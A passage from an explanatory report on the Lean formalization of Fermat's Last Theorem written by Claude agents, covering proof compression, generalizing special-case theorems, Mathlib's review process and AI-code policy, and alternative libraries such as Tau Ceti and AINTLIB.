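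  ha.add hb
```

The second proof is better for most purposes because it uses a Mathlib result that anyone can look up, but only the first shows why the theorem is true. A single call to a powerful automatic command can be just as short without showing any of the reasoning.

In the arena, Rao and colleagues' system shortened proofs from CSLib and PhysLib, two human-reviewed libraries, by about 70% on average. The organizers may have picked unusually long proofs, but reviewers probably didn't miss that much waste, so some of what the system removed, such as named intermediate steps, was presumably there to help readers.

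In *Proof-Refactor*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the structure of proofs instead of their length. Their system picks out meaningful fragments of a proof, designs more general lemmas from them, proves those lemmas and then rewrites the original proof to use them. In one example, the proof that s ∩ t = t ∩ s for two sets makes the same argument twice, once for each direction, with s and t exchanged. A single lemma about any two sets can replace both halves.

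Fu and colleagues compared their system with an ordinary AI refactoring tool on 108 proofs, using an AI judge to rate the results for qualities such as structure, reuse and readability. On the 12 proofs from the 2025 Putnam competition, their system removed only 4.5% of the words while the ordinary tool removed 8.3%, yet their system scored higher, 4.27 against 3.96. On the other 96 proofs, their system scored higher and removed more. The judge isn't fully reliable, since it agreed with human reviewers on which version was better in only 75% of the 28 cases they checked. But the results suggest that length is a poor measure of quality.

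### What a general theorem adds

A compressed proof still proves the same statement. If the code's version of Ribet's theorem covers only Frey curves, cutting its proof from 10,000 lines to 1,000 doesn't help someone working with a different curve. A general theorem would cover that curve too, and could replace several special cases.

Generalizing small lemmas usually saves space. If three files prove the same inequality for integers, rational numbers and real numbers, one lemma about ordered rings can replace all three proofs.

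Simplifying the order-19 case of Mazur's torsion theorem may remove more code. The agents first proved this case separately, but their later argument for primes 17 and above may also cover it. If the final proof still uses the separate proof, the later argument may be able to replace it. This would fail if the later argument itself relies on the order-19 case, or if its Lean version applies only to Frey curves.

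Generalizing the deep theorems would probably make the code longer. An example is the discriminant lemma from day 4, which needs Ribet's theorem only in its general form.

Somebody who does write a general version can test it by deriving the old theorem from it:

```
theorem old_special_case (P : FreyPackage) : (conclusion for P's curve) :=
  new_general_theorem (P's curve) (proofs that the curve meets the conditions)
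```

If this compiles, the rest of the proof can keep using the old name. But because Frey curves don't exist, it is also worth applying the new theorem to a curve that does, such as y² + y = x³ + x² − 9x − 15. This may reveal whether the theorem's conditions are mistakenly too strict.

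## Whether any of it will be merged into Mathlib or other libraries

Mathlib will almost certainly never merge the repository as a whole. The project's README described the code as unsuitable for upstreaming as it stood, and Mathlib's reviewers could not review 13 million lines. But people may use parts of the code to write something that Mathlib does accept, and other libraries have much looser rules.

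### How code enters Mathlib

A contributor proposes a change to Mathlib as a pull request (PR), which shows exactly which lines would change and lets other people comment on them. The Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* describes the usual path:

1. The contributor discusses the idea on Zulip, the community's chat forum. A new topic should be something that mathematics departments teach or study. It should also interest some of the maintainers, because they will have to look after it.
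2. The contributor opens a PR, preferably a small one. Automatic checks compile it with the rest of Mathlib and run linters, which are programs that look for common faults.
3. The PR joins the review queue. Anyone may review it, and most PRs go back to the contributor with requests for changes, sometimes several times.
4. A reviewer who is satisfied recommends the PR to the maintainers. One of them gives the final approval, and a bot merges it.

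Reviewers can approve the easiest PRs immediately, but a PR generally doesn't count as easy if it changes more than 25 lines or adds a definition. The 7,300-line proof from day 10 is nearly 300 times that long.

The table compares Mathlib's main requirements with the Fermat code, mostly as Claude describes it in the assessment Anthropic published. The last column estimates how hard each problem would be to fix.

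| Mathlib's requirement | The Fermat code | Could an agent fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1,500 lines per file | Over 900 files are longer | Yes, though it would have to break up the longest proofs |
| Short lines and a standard file header | Fails both | Yes, with a script |
| A doc string on every definition and major theorem | No comments | Yes, but a person should check them |
| Names that follow Mathlib's conventions | Machine-made names for helper lemmas | Yes |
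| Few special heartbeat limits | About 11,700 files set their own | Only by rewriting slow proofs |
| Each theorem once, in its general form | Many repeated lemmas, and restricted versions of the deep theorems | The repeats, yes; general versions need new proofs |
| A contributor who understands the code | Claude agents wrote nearly all of it | No |

Claude expects the code to fail most of Mathlib's mechanical rules, such as those on file length, line length and headers. These failures are easy to count and the easiest to fix. The main obstacles to merging are in the last two rows. Even if an agent split every long file and added a doc string to every definition, a version of Ribet's theorem that covers only Frey curves would still be of no use to Mathlib.

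### The review queue

Mathlib had just under 2,000 open pull requests in September 2025 and over 2,600 by mid-2026. Over roughly the same period, the number of maintainers rose from 26 (the figure in an earlier talk by Rothgang) to 28. The number of open pull requests per maintainer therefore rose from about 77 to about 93.

Most open PRs aren't waiting for a reviewer, though, because they are unfinished, depend on other PRs, or need changes from their authors. The Mathlib Initiative's *Roadmap*, a plan for October 2025 to September 2026, put the review backlog at about 300 PRs, with a median wait of around two weeks. The Initiative, a Renaissance Philanthropy program that supports Mathlib's growth, calls the review queue the primary constraint on that growth. It planned to hire a team of research mathematicians as editors so that, by September 2026, 90% of review rounds would get a response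 in less than a week.

Shorter waits would help someone who submits a few hundred lines based on the Fermat code, but they wouldn't make it possible to review the whole repository.

### The policy on AI-written code

Mathlib allows AI-written code. Its policy acknowledges strong disagreement on the subject and stops short of a ban, but contributors have to name the AI tools they used in the PR description and explain how they used them. The central rule is about responsibility:

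- "It is essential that you can vouch for all the code submitted".
- Contributors must also "understand all the content written by an AI".

The Lean community says that a pull request made without that understanding may have "negative value", because its author expects other people to do the real work.

The policy also includes a judgment, dated March 2026, that "AI-written code fails to meet that bar by a large margin", where the bar is Mathlib's standard for generality, maintainability and fit with the rest of the library. AI models have improved since March, so this may be too harsh on what they could write now. The Fermat code was written in August, but it doesn't settle whether the judgment is out of date, because the agents were trying to prove a theorem, not write library code.

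Nobody could honestly vouch for the whole repository, since reading it would take years, but a contributor could easily vouch for a 200-line pull request they had rewritten using the Fermat code as a guide.

### What maintainers have said

Buzzard, a Mathlib maintainer, congratulated Anthropic on the proof in his Xena post. He added that his own work adding number theory to Mathlib is "ongoing", and he didn't suggest merging any of Anthropic's code. He later wrote with Avigad and other Lean experts that the code probably has little lasting value.

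Six months before the run, Lean users debated AI-written libraries in general. In *sloplib*, Buzzard (2026) asked what would go wrong if AI wrote and maintained its own copy of Mathlib with much lower standards. He wanted a coherent argument against the idea because he realized he didn't have one. Using the Tate curve as his example, he expected AI to write proofs ten times as long as an expert's, with unnecessary definitions, but also to prove the main theorem completely. This is a fair description of what Claude's agents wrote in August, which also included Tate curves.

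The proof has since tested several of the replies:

- Joseph Myers suspected that the extra length would multiply. If each layer of a theory is ten times too long, a result three layers up could need a thousand times as much code. The Fermat proof has far more than three layers and is nowhere near that long, probably because agents shared the theorems on cards, so waste inside one proof file didn't spread to the proofs above it.
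- Anatole Dedecker doubted that AI could prove anything without Mathlib's carefully designed API, the basic lemmas that make a definition usable, and expected it to struggle with an API of its own. The agents did build thousands of results on their own definitions. But they had Mathlib underneath, and human-written files to adapt for some of the hardest parts.
- Anne Baanen warned that such a library would soon need a lot of powerful machines, and Bryan Wang that it might no longer fit on a mathematician's own computer. The Fermat build has confirmed both concerns.

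Chris Birkbeck had a different worry, that a permissive library could harm Mathlib even if the two stay separate. People may not bother to write a good version of something when a bad one already exists, and those who do may get little credit. The Fermat release could have this effect as it stands, since a student who spends a year formalizing Néron models for Mathlib may now be told that Claude has already done it.

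The best argument for lower standards is speed. AI can't work on problems in the Langlands program, a large part of modern number theory, until somebody defines the program's objects in Lean. Buzzard suggested that an AI-written library might have those definitions sooner, since Mathlib moves slowly.

In a separate discussion that month, Johan Commelin, another maintainer, argued for keeping the standards, stressing that this was a personal opinion. Commelin wrote that AI code is so easy to generate that it isn't clear why people should spend time reviewing it, and saw no point in risking Mathlib's reputation for quality on code that "hasn't been battle-tested".

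The work of maintaining the Fermat code is probably a stronger argument against merging it than reputation is. If Mathlib contained millions of lines this fragile, almost any change to a basic definition could leave its contributor with hundreds of repairs. Agents could make the repairs, but then a volunteer who wanted to improve a definition would have to pay for the agents.

Mathlib could also move faster without lowering its standards. Myers suggested that AI could take over the more mechanical parts of review, and Morrison (2026), in *botbaki*, replied with a link to a tool for this. Grants could help too. Anthropic offers them for larger scientific projects, and its announcement of the proof lists improving Lean or Mathlib as a possible use.

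### The pieces that Mathlib lacks

Claude's advice to use the Fermat files as a reference is about these pieces of missing infrastructure:

| Piece | What it is | Use in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Hecke algebras | Rings built from the Hecke operators on modular forms | The ring T in R = T |
| Galois representations of eigenforms | The matrices attached to a modular form | Comparing modular forms with elliptic curves |
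| Modular curves and their Jacobians | Curves whose points stand for elliptic curves with extra data, and the groups built from those curves | Mazur's and Ribet's arguments |
| Néron models | The best version of an elliptic curve or Jacobian over the integers | Reducing a Jacobian modulo a prime |
| Finite flat group schemes | Finite groups given by equations that keep their size modulo every prime | Controlling the representation at the prime p |
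| Tate curves | A description of elliptic curves that degenerate mildly | Removing primes from the level |
| Deformation rings and Taylor–Wiles patching | Rings that describe possible Galois representations, and a method for comparing them with T | The ring R, and the proof that R = T |

The definitions are better candidates for merging than the named theorems because other parts of number theory use the same objects. A Néron model, for example, can be defined without mentioning Frey curves, although the agents may have proved only the properties that this proof needs.

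Some pieces are easier to extract than others. For deformation rings and patching, a contributor would do better to start from the Imperial project's files. Even stating the basic theorems about Jacobians, which a person asked the agents to prioritize during the run, requires a great deal of algebraic geometry.

### An example: finite flat group schemes

A group scheme is, roughly, a set of equations whose solutions in any commutative ring form a group. One example is x³ = 1, whose solutions form a group under multiplication. "Finite" and "flat" together ensure that the number of solutions, counted properly, doesn't change when one reduces modulo a prime. Over the complex numbers, x³ = 1 has three solutions. Modulo 3 it has only one, but that solution counts three times because x³ − 1 equals (x − 1)³.

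Before adding the general theory to Mathlib, a contributor would look for related work. Mathlib already has Hopf algebras, which describe group schemes through their functions, and existing pull requests may cover part of the topic.

The next step is the definition. An agent might propose something like this (the name is invented):

```
/-- The group scheme over `R` with ring of functions `H` is finite and flat. -/
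class IsFiniteFlatGroup (R H : Type*)
    [CommRing R] [CommRing H] [HopfAlgebra R H] : Prop where
  finite : Module.Finite R H
  flat : Module.Flat R H
```

This compiles in principle and has a doc string, but a reviewer might still reject it. In May 2025, Buzzard (2025), in *accelerating FLT (with tactics or AI)*, asked how AI could help his project, and Yaël Dillies replied with some typical review comments that an AI would need to act on. One was "Use this existing definition". That applies here because Mathlib already has `Module.Finite` and `Module.Flat`, so a theorem can assume both and the new name adds nothing. Another reviewer might want a geometric definition that also works when the base isn't a single ring.

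The Fermat code is useful at this point, because it shows what the definition has to support. The contributor can search it for files that combine the two ideas:

```
grep -rl "HopfAlgebra" Definitions Theorems | xargs grep -l "Flat"
```

For example, if many of the statements are about kernels of maps between group schemes, the new definition should make kernels easy to handle. The agents may have used different names, so the search may need other terms.

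Then come the theorems, and here the demand for generality involves real mathematics. Michel Raynaud proved that, for odd p, a commutative finite flat group scheme of p-power size over the p-adic integers is determined by its solutions over extensions of the p-adic numbers, together with the Galois symmetries. Suppose the agents had proved this only for p ≥ 17. A reviewer would ask when it really holds, and the contributor couldn't simply delete the condition, because the theorem is false for p = 2. Compare these two groups:

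- x² = 1, with multiplication;
- x² = x, whose solutions 0 and 1 form a group under the rule x + y − 2xy.

Over the 2-adic numbers, both equations have two solutions and define the same group. Modulo 2, the first has only the solution 1, while the second has 0 and 1, so the group schemes are different. Mathlib's maintainers would want at least the version for all odd p, and Raynaud's own theorem is even more general.

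Finally, the contributor has to split the work into small PRs and state in each description how AI was involved. Suppose there are ten PRs, each depending on the one before and each needing three rounds of review. At two weeks a round, the contributor would wait 60 weeks for reviewers. If the Mathlib Initiative met its target of one week, the wait for most of those rounds would total at most about 30 weeks. Working in parallel wouldn't help much, because a PR that depends on an unmerged one doesn't appear on the review queue.

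The Fermat code therefore can't shorten the slowest part of the process, but it can lower the risk of choosing a bad definition, because a contributor can see in advance which lemmas the proof of a deep theorem used.

### How the Imperial project does it

Contributors to the Imperial project write its general results to Mathlib's standard from the start and submit them as pull requests. Mathlib has an FLT label for these pull requests and similar labels for other projects that contribute to it, including those on Carleson's theorem and sphere packing.

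In December 2025, Buzzard said that AI-written proofs of small lemmas didn't interest him, because he would have to maintain a "crappy unidiomatic" proof for the years the project will run, and people usually fill in the small lemmas quickly anyway. He said the bottleneck was the big theorems that the project assumes, and that it would be great if an AI could formalize, for example, a 100-page paper by Mazur with all its references.

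Eight months later, Claude's agents proved part of what he had asked for. To replace the Imperial project's assumption, somebody would have to extend their result from Frey curves to all elliptic curves over the rationals and translate it into the project's definitions. That work would most naturally start with the parts of the branch that don't mention Frey curves, such as the proof that J̃ has finitely many rational points.

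Buzzard also has a grant for getting people to write formal definitions and theorem statements from modern mathematics. If AI systems then proved those statements, the proofs might be ugly, but the statements would already be in a form other people could use. The Fermat agents wrote nearly all their own statements, which is one reason their results are hard to move into other libraries.

The FLT label is no evidence that a PR comes from Anthropic's code, because it marks work from the Imperial project. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor its companion document mentions a PR to Mathlib. Since contributors have to disclose their use of AI, a search of PR descriptions should find most submissions based on the code:

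```
gh pr list --repo leanprover-community/mathlib4 --state all \
  --search "anthropics fermats-last-theorem"
```

The search would miss a contributor who disclosed the use of AI without naming the repository.

### Other libraries

The simplest option is to leave the code in its own repository. The Lean community recommends this for projects whose developers want to move quickly or whose subject doesn't match the maintainers' interests. Commelin also said that, on principle, a formal proof that P implies Q should stay outside Mathlib if P is known to be true but nobody has formalized its proof. This applies to the Imperial project's reduction of Fermat's Last Theorem to results from the 1980s. It doesn't apply to Anthropic's code, which proves every result it relies on, but the code's size and form keep it out of Mathlib anyway.

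These are the main alternatives to Mathlib for AI-written code:

| Library | Who checks contributions | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Prove2Me's corpus | Lean; people also check the goals, definitions and main lemmas of each mission | 186 missions in September 2026 |
| Lean Pool | AI agents maintain it | 3.2 million lines |
| Tau Ceti | AI reviewers, following rules that people write | 6.5 million lines |
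| AINTLIB | AI reviewers | nine listed projects |

Prove2Me would be the easiest fit, since the agents wrote the cards in its format. DAPLab lists missions, which are projects with a main goal, in number theory, algebraic topology, combinatorics and other fields. A moderator reviews each mission before it goes live. Chen and colleagues describe the platform as an application layer, where researchers can formalize their own papers, however far these are from existing libraries. It therefore has no rule against special cases, but nobody is assigned to turn them into general theorems.

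AINTLIB, a number theory library that includes modular forms and Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes, is closer in subject. Agents on four Claude accounts maintain it, working through tickets to clean up code, generalize a result or break up a long proof. The Fermat code needs all three kinds of work, but it would be a very large addition for four accounts to maintain.

Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin also designed a library called merely-true in late 2025, but never launched it. *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, by thequantummilkman, quotes its proposed rules. The library would automatically merge anything from an approved contributor that compiled without `sorry` or new axioms. At each Lean upgrade, it would delete every file that no longer compiled, and agents could later repair and restore them. Under that rule, the upgrade from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 would have removed at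 least 5,672 of the Fermat proof files.

Tau Ceti is probably the library most likely to include parts of the code. The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative are incubating it. According to its README, people write the roadmaps, which are plans for formalizing an area of mathematics, and AI systems write and review all the code. The library is meant to cover foundational mathematics, roughly what graduate students at a specialist conference would know, while recent research belongs in other projects. Néron models and finite flat group schemes fit that scope well, and Jacobians are already on a roadmap.

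Its rules are looser than Mathlib's, but it has quite a few:

- A PR may add at most 3,000 lines, and a new file may have at most 1,250, which is stricter than Mathlib's limit.
- AI reviewers check generality, naming, documentation, reuse and the quality of proofs, among other things.
- They also look for vacuous statements, meaning statements that are true only because they apply to nothing.
- Contributors pay for the AI that writes their code.

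The rule against vacuous statements would exclude any theorem that applies only to Frey packages, since none exist. The limit on PR size would also make importing the whole proof impractical. Even the 10.5 million lines that remain without boilerplate would need 3,500 PRs and more than double the size of the library.

Somebody could instead propose a roadmap for, say, Néron models, and agents could then write a general version using the Fermat files as a guide. People would still review the roadmap, but the code wouldn't have to wait for Mathlib's human reviewers. The general version would also be easier to reuse than the original. By late August 2026, the *TauCeti* page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, listed nine other packages that depended on Tau Ceti.

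Tau Ceti won't submit any of its code to Mathlib, but Mathlib contributors may take material from it and rework it. So a piece of the Fermat proof could reach Mathlib after agents have generalized it and a person has rewritten it in a form they understand.
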